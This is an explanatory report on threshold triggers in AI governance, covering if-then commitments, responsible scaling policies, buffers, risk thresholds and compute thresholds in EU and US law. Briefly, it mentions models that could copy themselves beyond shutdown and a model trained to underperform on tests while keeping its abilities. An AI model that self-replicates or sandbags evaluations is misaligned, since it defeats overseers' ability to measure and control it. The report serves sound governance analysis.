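# Threshold Triggers in AI Governance and the Assumption That Danger Arrives at Identifiable Points

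## What a governance trigger is and what it assumes

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), a *trigger* is a rule that imposes a duty once a measured quantity passes a set threshold or someone judges that a set condition has been met. Developers of large AI models have built safety policies around such rules since 2023, and legislators have since taken up the idea. Under a typical rule, if a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, its developer must have certain *safeguards* in place. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as filters against misuse, limits on access, and protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run).

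The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, contained a rule of this form. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and gave an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as its example of basic training. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps the rule for chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

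### The five parts of a trigger

A governance trigger has five parts: a quantity to watch, a threshold, a measurement, the time left to act, and a response.

The quantity here is *uplift*, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with a stated baseline. Measured uplift depends heavily on that baseline. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) set the baseline at what people could already do using search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models so that it could not use a rival's dangerous product to excuse its own.

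The threshold depends on the word "significantly", which is hard to apply as it stands. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this kind of policy, offered a more precise version in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. His version considers a person with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses the line if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This still does not define "catastrophically damaging", though Karnofsky mentioned the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference.

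The reading is the evidence a developer uses to judge which side of the threshold a model is on. Nobody can run a conclusive experiment, because the participants would have to build and release a weapon. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes several substitutes. Novices can attempt comparable laboratory work with a harmless stand-in. A human expert can play a future model over chat, which shows where advice helps most. The cheapest substitute is to ask the model chemistry and biology questions, and most tests in 2024 were of this simpler kind. These questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them would probably be a poor weapons adviser, but doing well is much weaker evidence that a model would be a good one. Any reading also depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do through prompts, tools or further training.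 Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to test models without their safety training, because a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it.

The *lead time* is the interval between a trigger firing and the hazard becoming real. A developer can lengthen it by keeping a *buffer*, a distance between the line at which it acts and the level it believes to be dangerous. Infrequent testing shortens it. The 2025 policy called for a preliminary check on each model, and a full round of tests if the model was notably more capable than the last fully tested model or if six months of improvements in prompting and fine-tuning methods had accumulated. Ideally, the full round would take about a month.

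The response in Anthropic's rule was a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Some were meant to stop users from getting dangerous help from the model, even through persistent attempts to trick it, and others to stop criminals, terrorists and most other attackers from stealing the weights. If the safeguards were not ready, the company could use temporary measures, such as switching to a weaker model for the dangerous subject. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was theft, delete the weights.

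### Kinds of line

A rule like this one is an *if-then commitment*, a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, with delay if they are not. The line it draws is a *capability threshold*, a described level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Other triggers use other kinds of lines.

A *compute threshold* is a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and the European Union and California have written such thresholds into law. Anthropic used a related threshold to decide when to test. It considered a model notably more capable, and put it through the full round of tests, once the model's performance had risen by as much as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" would bring. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more operations.

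A *risk threshold* is set directly in terms of the probability and size of harm. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares company policies with government guidance, gives an example in which a model would belong in the class above ASL-3 if its risk before any safeguards exceeded 1 in 10,000 a year. The suggested threshold for ASL-3 itself is a hundred times lower. Risk thresholds are the closest to what people care about, but they are probably the hardest to apply, because someone has to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Compute is fairly easy for a developer to count, but the count is a poor guide to weapons risk.

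A *red line* marks a capability, behaviour or use that a rule prohibits outright. An example would be a ban on any AI system that can copy itself to other computers without human approval. The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024 came close to setting one. According to the text reproduced in the Carnegie Endowment paper, they committed, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Unlike a red line, this commitment still allows a model if its safeguards are good enough.

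Two other terms describe rules that can look like triggers. A *scope condition* is a test, based on a measure such as company revenue or training compute, that decides who a rule covers, and it need not imply that danger begins at the cutoff. A *standing duty* applies regardless of a model's measured capability. For example, Anthropic has committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

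### Where the approach came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the approach in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Anthropic put the first company policy into effect on September 19, 2023, crediting ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano for the framework. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) followed a week later. METR wanted each developer to state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous. It listed five things a good policy should cover: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Accountability concerns whether developers keep their commitments, which is separate from how the trigger works.

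Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the higher AI levels covered systems that nobody had built. Its first policy therefore defined only the level of its current models and the next one up, and promised to define each later level before the company trained models that would reach the level below it. Anthropic called this "building the airplane while flying it".

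Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea in 2023. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment paper restated it in general terms, for regulators as well as companies. By then, three companies had published fairly detailed frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Williams and Freund wrote *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* in 2026, shortly after Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause. They count eleven companies that followed Anthropic's lead, and they trace laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to these frameworks.

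### Why people who disagree about risk can agree on a trigger

Triggers are attractive largely because, until a model shows a dangerous capability, a company need only have a plan and test its models regularly. If no such capability ever appears, development carries on as before. An article in the newsletter Transformer, written amid calls for "evidence-based" AI policy, made this its main argument for triggers.

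A trigger allows people with very different forecasts to agree on the same text. Karnofsky argued in the Carnegie Endowment paper that someone who thinks the triggering capability is imminent will expect important safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it is very distant, or will never come, will expect the agreement to require little beyond some tests. METR made the same argument to supporters of a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, adding in parentheses that the approach would work "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate".

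The two camps have agreed on a conditional but expect different things from it, and their agreement seems likely to last only while both would accept the same test result as settling the "if". If the results are unclear, the worried camp can treat the doubt as a reason to act and the other camp can treat it as a reason to wait, so they return to their original disagreement, now argued in terms of measurement. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company would act as though a model had crossed the threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. That is a sensible precaution, but it gives up part of the bargain, because missing evidence of safety can then lead to expensive measures without any positive evidence of danger.

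Some of the benefits do not depend on accurate readings. A company that knows which safeguards it will need can start hiring and building early, and the Carnegie Endowment paper quotes Anthropic on how much its security and other safety teams had to grow to be ready for ASL-3. Strong protection of weights also helps against threats that nobody has listed. However, Karnofsky acknowledged that the method is a poor fit for risks that build up over many smaller incidents, where there may be no capability to name in advance and people may do better to notice trouble and react.

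### The locatability assumption

An if-then commitment rests on the assumption that people can identify the point where danger begins before a model reaches it. This assumption has no established name, so this report uses the term *locatability assumption*. The assumption contains three claims.

1. There is a point. For a given hazard, some level of capability separates models whose risk is acceptable under existing safeguards from models whose risk is not.
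2. People can recognise it. The available tests show which side of the point a model is on, with errors small enough to act on.
3. People can recognise it early enough. The warning comes with at least as much lead time as the response takes.

The first claim has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, danger begins more or less abruptly at some level of ability. In the weak version, risk may rise smoothly, and there only has to be a level below which it is acceptably low. Officials can then draw a line by convention, much as they set speed limits, even though a car doesn't suddenly become dangerous at the limit. If-then commitments need only the weak version. Even so, the acceptable level can move when the model has not changed, so testing the model is only part of determining whether it is safe enough. Karnofsky observed in the Carnegie Endowment paper that tight enough control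 of materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis might make these weapons infeasible to produce even with expert advice. Anthropic likewise allowed in 2023 that a model needing ASL-3 safeguards might later need only ASL-2 if society's defences improved.

Even supporters of triggers are cautious about the second claim. Karnofsky thought it would probably never be possible to fully rule out that a model has a given dangerous capability. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached another of the company's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

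The history of the buffer bears on the third claim. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, with tests at every fourfold increase. A model that only just passed would therefore still be about one and a half times short of the dangerous level at the next test (6 ÷ 4 = 1.5). This works only if someone can say how much compute separates a model from danger, and in October 2024 Anthropic reported that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this. It removed the figure from the policy. How much warning is enough also depends on who has to respond. A year might be enough for a company with its safeguards half built, but it would be too short for a legislature that waited for the crossing and then needed another 24 months to pass a law. That delay was the reason for the Transformer article's argument for setting up a framework beforehand.

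### Two pictures of the critical period

The assumption's reliability depends partly on the shape of the *critical period*, the time when mistakes with advanced AI could become catastrophic or irreversible.

One possibility is that danger arrives at a single sharp threshold. METR's example of a model that can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles without help fits this fairly well. Before a model can do this, a theft of its weights is serious but perhaps containable. Afterwards, with even a few human helpers, the copies might be impractical to shut down. METR suggested that developers test for the ability regularly and, if it appeared before their security was good enough, confine the model to extremely secure settings or pause development. If danger does arrive this way, it makes sense to identify the threshold and be ready when a model reaches it.

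In the other picture, there is no clear boundary. Abilities arrive piecemeal, test results are mixed, and developers spend a long time in a *zone of ambiguity*, where they can show neither that risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic allowed for something like this in a footnote to its 2025 policy, which mentions a possible "substantial period" when models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company cannot rule out the risk. A trigger with a cautious default would fire when developers enter the zone, possibly long before anyone could do harm, while one that requires proof of danger would fire when they leave it, possibly too late.

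Sudden and gradual increases in danger may be hard to tell apart as they happen, because poor tests make a sudden increase look gradual too. Better tests would help much more if the problem is poor measurement than if the danger itself grows gradually. The danger covered by the biological weapons rule could arrive either way. Lack of one laboratory skill might hold novices back until a model supplies it, or each new model might make the work a little easier.

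## The conditions a trigger must meet to work

Any of the five parts of a trigger can fail, and so can the people who operate it. To work, a trigger has to meet six conditions:

1. The quantity tracks the hazard.
2. Testers can measure the quantity reliably.
3. The trigger fires early enough.
4. Outsiders can verify the reading.
5. The companies that the trigger binds cannot cheaply avoid it.
6. The response is feasible, and the company will carry it out.

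The conditions on tracking, measurement and timing are checkable versions of the assumption that danger arrives at identifiable points. The conditions on verification, avoidance and response would matter even if everyone could see where danger began.

### Tracking and measuring the hazard

Nobody can measure future harm directly, so developers measure proxies for it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes training compute as a proxy for capabilities, and capabilities as a proxy for risk. Capabilities are an incomplete proxy because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

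A trigger fails the tracking condition if danger grows while the measured quantity stays the same, or if the quantity rises while danger does not. Anthropic's first policy had the second problem. It called for ASL-3 safeguards if a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided, defined as succeeding at half of a set of test tasks. In 2024 the company decided that this level of ability did not warrant those safeguards and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing.

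Measurement can underestimate or overestimate how dangerous a model is. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless, and a model that has only memorised similar tasks can look dangerous. Karnofsky (2024) warned of both errors in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

Testers can also run out of hard tests. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, described this problem in a February 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. Developers were arguing that their models were safe because the models could not do dangerous things, and to show this they needed tests that the models failed. METR had spent months building AI research tasks meant to take a human expert eight hours. Models already did about as well on them as people did in the first two hours, and Painter thought even tasks this hard might soon be too easy. He also distinguished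 exploring what a model can do from making tests harder until it starts to fail. Only the second gives an upper limit on its abilities, and a company's public report can easily blur the two.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company could not specify in much detail beforehand which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold. So the policy now asks developers for a strong argument that risk is low, and it acknowledges that they may disagree about what makes an argument good enough.

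### Verification, avoidance and response

Publishing test results is not enough for verification. Painter worried that companies would release detailed evaluations that no technically skilled outsider would read closely enough to judge whether the tests were good proxies for the threshold. Karnofsky thought the long-run success of if-then commitments would probably depend on qualified external auditors and regulation.

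Under Anthropic's current policy, part of the verification itself depends on a trigger. The company must obtain a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits information important for judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has passed that threshold, so if it wrongly concludes that none has, no review is required. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, provides a partial remedy because it can request a review of any risk report. Anthropic also commissions an outside check roughly once a year, but this covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

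A company can avoid setting off a trigger by biasing its risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues point out that such estimates are uncertain and subjective enough for a company to produce the result it wants. They suggest having separate assessors each estimate one step towards a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent or releasing it, so that nobody estimates the total risk alone.

A developer can also avoid a trigger by changing the test. Under its first policy, Anthropic would pause training if a test fired before its safeguards were ready, then analyse whether the test had been too conservative. If so, the company could write new tests, update the policy with its board's approval, and resume training. Developers need some provision like this because tests do misfire, but it lets a company that wants to continue decide whether its own test was right. A competitor that never adopted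 the policy isn't subject to the trigger.

The response to a trigger can fail because a company lacks the means or the will to carry it out. Painter noted that some frontier AI companies have fewer than 30 people, and had been told that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean halting research and moving the entire team onto security. Even if the trigger at such a company worked, the company could be unable to respond. As for will, Anthropic promised in 2023 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but by 2026 it would no longer commit unilaterally to the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry.

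A trigger may still do some good even if the response might not follow. In the 2026 essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that one original aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and that the commitments didn't have to be ironclad for this, as long as falling short would be embarrassing. That seems right about preparation, but such a trigger gives much less protection if a dangerous model arrives before the safeguards are ready.

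### How large the buffer must be

Suppose a model scores just below the trigger threshold. Its successors keep improving until the next test, then while testers interpret the results, and then while engineers build safeguards. The buffer between the threshold and the dangerous level of capability has to cover growth over all three periods, and it has to be larger still if tests understate what a model can do.

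If growth is steady, the required buffer is:

buffer = error factor × 2^(total delay ÷ doubling time)

Here the buffer is a multiple of effective compute. The total delay is the interval between tests plus the time to read the results and build safeguards. An error factor of 1 means the tests are accurate, and a factor of 2 means a model could be twice as far along as it appears.

Take six months between tests, one month to read the results and six months to build safeguards, for a total of 13 months. The first two figures resemble the schedule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), and the third is an assumption. With accurate tests, the buffer depends on the speed of growth and on whether the developer pauses once it has read the results:

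| Effective compute doubles every | Buffer if growth continues for all 13 months | Buffer if the developer pauses after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | about 9.5-fold | about 3.4-fold |
| 2 months | about 90-fold | about 11-fold |

Growing twice as fast squares the required buffer. An error factor of 2 would double every figure in the table.

The growth rates are illustrative, but they are close to an example in Anthropic's current policy, which describes a doubling in the rate of progress as effective compute growing 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. With a 13-month delay, those rates would require buffers of about 117-fold and 11-fold, respectively.

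The sixfold growth allowed by Anthropic's original buffer takes a little over ten months at a doubling every four months, and about five at a doubling every two months. Both are well short of 13 months. However, Anthropic had not designed the buffer to cover the time needed to build safeguards, because it had promised to pause training if they were not ready. It tested at every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The remaining factor of 1.5 only had to cover growth during testing. That factor lasts about 2.3 months at the slower rate and 1.2 months at the faster one, enough for a quick evaluation but not a long one.

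The sixfold buffer therefore worked only if the company kept its promise to pause. Even then, the pause would stop only the company's own training. Users could still find better ways to prompt a released model, and competitors could keep training theirs.

Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because it could not make confident predictions, and the formula would not have provided them. The formula gives the size of a buffer, but using it requires knowing where the dangerous level lies on the scale of effective compute. The company instead required an argument that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available methods. It also required informal forecasts of how test results would change before the next full round of tests.

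It also lengthened the calendar interval for full tests from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had led teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. The three extra months raise the required buffer by a factor of about 1.7 at the slower growth rate and 2.8 at the faster one. To justify the change on timing alone, the more thorough tests would have to reduce the error factor by at least as much. Dropping a buffer figure that nobody could justify was reasonable, but it left outsiders with no stated buffer to compare with the pace of progress.

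### How sure to be before acting

A developer also has to decide how likely danger must be before it acts. It can make two mistakes. A false alarm means paying for safeguards that a harmless model did not need, at a cost of C_false. A miss means leaving a dangerous model without them, at a cost of C_miss. If the probability that the model is dangerous is p, then acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when:

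p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1 percent.

A 1 percent chance that a model is dangerous can be enough to act on, but it is very far from proof. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance at 0.5 percent, then sees a test result that is three times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The probability rises to about 1.5 percent. Reaching 95 percent from the same start would take evidence about 3,800 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. A cautious trigger fires on the weak evidence, and the strong evidence might arrive years later or not at all. Most of the zone of ambiguity lies between these two probabilities.

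A well-designed trigger will therefore usually seem to have been wrong. If the developer's probabilities are accurate, about 99 of every 100 models that set off the trigger at exactly 1 percent will turn out to be safe. The developer has accepted those false alarms to catch the one dangerous model, but after several in a row, colleagues and investors may decide that the trigger is broken. The developer should count some of that lost trust in C_false, which would raise the threshold a little.

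The right line also depends on the response. If a pause is ten times as burdensome as the safeguards and a miss is as harmful as before, the line for pausing is about 9 percent. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the harm, the line for using them rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. A developer could therefore take light measures early and save burdensome ones for stronger evidence.

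The formula treats a loss ten times larger as exactly ten times worse. Some regulators are stricter. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry, where the acceptable probability of an accident falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. They recommend a wider margin of safety when harm is more serious and harder to reverse.

### Using acceptable risk to set the capability threshold

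The error formula assumes that someone knows what counts as dangerous. Koessler and colleagues argue that developers should first set a risk threshold based on how much risk society is willing to accept. They would then map the ways a model's abilities could lead to harm and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. This level becomes the capability threshold. Developers would base day-to-day decisions mostly on capability tests, because risk estimates are still too unreliable to determine whether to release a model.

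A rough calculation shows how the frequency of attempts could change a threshold. Karnofsky's example for biological weapons was a model that gives a determined novice a 10 percent chance of success. If one such person makes an attempt every ten years and would fail without the model, the result is one successful attack per century, or a risk of 1 percent a year. That is a hundred times the annual risk of 1 in 10,000 that IAPS used as an example for its class above ASL-3. Under these assumptions, a developer that accepted the IAPS figure would have to set its capability threshold well below a 10 percent chance of success. If attempts were a thousand times rarer, the 10 percent threshold would be stricter than necessary.

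Koessler and colleagues think companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and paid too little attention to how likely one would be. Risk thresholds correct this, and they give different hazards a common unit. Without one, a company might accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons and not notice. Choosing the acceptable level beforehand also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide it is fine.

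The main objection to risk thresholds is still that nobody can estimate the risks well. The relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have intelligence about people who might misuse them. Even in established industries, people disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. They conclude that risk thresholds should for now inform decisions but not settle them, and that regulators have a better claim than companies to set the thresholds, since the public bears much of the harm.

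Of the six conditions, the proposal mainly improves tracking. Capability tests remain just as hard to run, and the threshold now depends on an estimate that is even harder to check. A regulator might have to produce its own estimate to verify it. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger could assume that attacks are rare and use that assumption to justify a high capability threshold before anyone had tested a model. The proposal also leaves timing unsettled, because a developer that knows where danger begins still has to decide how far below that point to act.

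British nuclear regulation partly solves the problem of a single line by using two. It treats a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A similar middle band for AI would give developers something to do before a model crosses the upper line. It would work less well when the developer does not know whether the risk is large or small.

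### Karnofsky's criteria for tripwires

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for choosing the capabilities that should set off an if-then commitment, which he called tripwires. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company. The criteria are:

1. There is a plausible account of how the capability could harm society.
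2. Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards.
3. Without those safeguards, the potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for at least a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

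The criteria on harm and damage address tracking, and they exclude some capabilities that sound dangerous. For example, a model might be very good at fraud, but early incidents could lead banks to improve their defences before losses became catastrophic. The criterion on difficult safeguards reserves the method for cases that need it, because if an easy measure would remove a risk, a developer can adopt it straight away.

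For measurement, Karnofsky introduced *limit evals*, the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could practically run within about a year. In one example, a model guides an amateur through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that succeeds might still be harmless in the real world, but there would be no practical way to find out, so Karnofsky would assume a strong possibility of danger and act. Developers could then design tests that are easier to run, using tasks a model would have to manage to pass the limit eval.

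A limit eval is a poor choice for the test that fires the trigger. If designing and running one took a year, the delay in the earlier illustration would grow from 13 months to 24, and the required buffer from about 9.5-fold to 64-fold, even at the slower growth rate. It makes more sense to use quicker tests to fire the trigger early, then a limit eval to check whether the alarm was false.

Karnofsky deliberately left out enforcement, transparency and accountability, so the criteria barely cover verification or avoidance. They also make timing harder, because they favour capabilities that might arrive soon and whose safeguards are difficult to build. The tripwires that best meet the criteria are therefore likely to need the largest buffers relative to the time available.

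## Training compute as the trigger

Timing is much less of a problem with training compute than with Karnofsky's tripwires, because a developer can calculate how much compute a model will use before training starts. This is one reason legislators in Europe and the United States have used training compute to identify models that need closer attention.

### How developers estimate it

Language models learn from text that developers have split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the computer first makes a prediction (the forward pass) and then calculates how to adjust every parameter, or learned number, to improve it (the backward pass). The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. So:

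training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One image model in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours on chips running at half their peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second, or about 10^23 FLOP.

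The main line in EU law is 10^25 FLOP. Two cases fall on either side of it:

- A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the line.
- A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the line.

The smaller model would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold with no increase in size if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The Commission accepts compute estimates within a 30 percent margin of error. That margin changes neither result, but it could matter for a model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, whose true figure might be just over 10^25.

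The formula covers the main training run, but EU law also requires developers to count the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating any training data that they keep private, including samples they throw away. They can leave out safety testing and failed experiments.

### The legal lines

| Rule | Line | What crossing it sets off | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks and maintain security | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
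| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and test results | Revoked in 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning | Some duties for every developer over the line, but most only for those with revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, following California | Disclosures and incident reports, with the heaviest duties on large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

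The EU's threshold creates a presumption that a developer can challenge. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can happen before training begins. The developer may argue that its model is an exception because it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept a model's safeguards as grounds for an exception.

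The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider the quality of the training data, the number of users and other criteria. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel's members were not in place until June 2026, nearly two years after the Act entered into force.

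The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, but *Article 51* (European Commission, consolidated text of 27 July) still sets the compute threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. A week later, the Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

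In the United States, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order when he took office, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal. States then adopted the order's main threshold of 10^26 operations. Under California's two-tier system, anyone who starts training a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer", but most duties also depend on the company's revenue, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. New York legislators had originally combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million, but the final law uses California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

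Both state laws face some federal uncertainty. In December 2025 Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### How many models are over the lines

In July 2024, developers had officially reported one model available in the EU above 10^25 FLOP, and there were perhaps a handful of others, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). By April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass that threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the count above 30 that May, but the number is rough because it comes from a second-hand report of figures from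 the research group Epoch AI.

No developer had officially reported a model above the American threshold of 10^26 operations by July 2024. The leading models at that time were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace the whole range would rise tenfold in about 20 months, so the newest leading models have probably been above the threshold since early 2026.

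### A filter or a verdict

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter. Companies plan large training runs carefully because of the expense, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take and can secure its weights from the start. Cloud providers can check the amount without seeing the company's code or data. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A company could train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping its abilities, but using less compute with the same algorithms generally makes a model less capable.

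The filter also spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a 10^25 run would cost $7 million at 2024 prices, and for a 10^26 run $70 million. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without a filter, regulators would have to require expensive tests on thousands of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, and they want it to trigger mainly notification and testing. The test results would determine which safeguards a model needs, and a developer could drop early precautions that proved unnecessary. Used this way, a compute threshold is close to a scope condition, though it has to be low enough that dangerous models rarely fall below it.

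Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that anyone knows where to set such a threshold. Neither the EU nor the US government justified the number it chose. Researchers have found *scaling laws*, which predict how a model's error in guessing the next word falls as compute rises, but these are much less useful for predicting when a particular ability will appear. Some abilities improve erratically with scale, and researchers often fit the curves to fewer than 100 models. Scaling laws are least reliable for forecasting a specific ability several years ahead, which is what a regulator concerned about biological weapons needs to do.

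Hooker also cites small models that outperform much larger ones. On one public leaderboard, the best average score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares the models' size rather than their training compute. The European Commission's examples include a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and one with 3.8 billion that took only 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model was trained on about eleven times as many tokens. A small model that outperforms a larger one may simply have had more training, which a compute threshold would count.

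The executive order's separate compute threshold for biology models is a better example for Hooker's argument. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded that threshold by a factor of six, yet models of this kind did not seem clearly riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data. The general threshold, which is a thousand times higher, would then apply, even though the model might still be good at biology.

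The disagreement is mostly about dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold and so might never be tested. Heim and Koessler expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust, while Hooker thinks it is already changing too quickly for a fixed threshold.

### What loosens the link

Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that better algorithms improved language models as much as doubling the training compute every nine months would have. If that pace held, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would take about 6 × 10^23 three years later, a sixteenfold reduction. That is less than a tenth of the compute in the 70-billion-parameter case.

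The research dates from 2024 or earlier, and the pace may have changed. The ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's example is fairly close to the older figure of tenfold, which combines fourfold growth in compute with 2.5-fold gains from algorithms. At the example's faster rate of 81-fold, algorithms would have to improve about twentyfold a year if compute still grew fourfold, and a capability that needed 10^26 operations would need only 10^25 about nine months later. A fixed threshold could then be out of date before a legislature finished debating it.

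In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, passing on some of the larger model's abilities at much lower cost. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller one's total.

Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model generates one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the 70-billion-parameter model, and those tokens are kept private. At two operations per parameter for each forward pass, generating them takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. This raises the smaller model's total from 6.3 × 10^24 to about 7.1 × 10^24, still under the EU line. Counting the larger model's training as well would raise it to about 4.5 × 10^25. The Commission's choice to leave that training out is defensible, since one large model might help to train hundreds of small ones, most of them harmless. But it also makes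 it easy for a small model to acquire dangerous knowledge from a large one while staying under the line.

Developers can also improve a finished model at run time by letting it reason for longer, generate several answers and pick the best, or use tools. Research from 2023, cited by Hooker and by Heim and Koessler, found that improvements after the main training run could raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with between 5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP might then perform like an unimproved model trained at the EU threshold.

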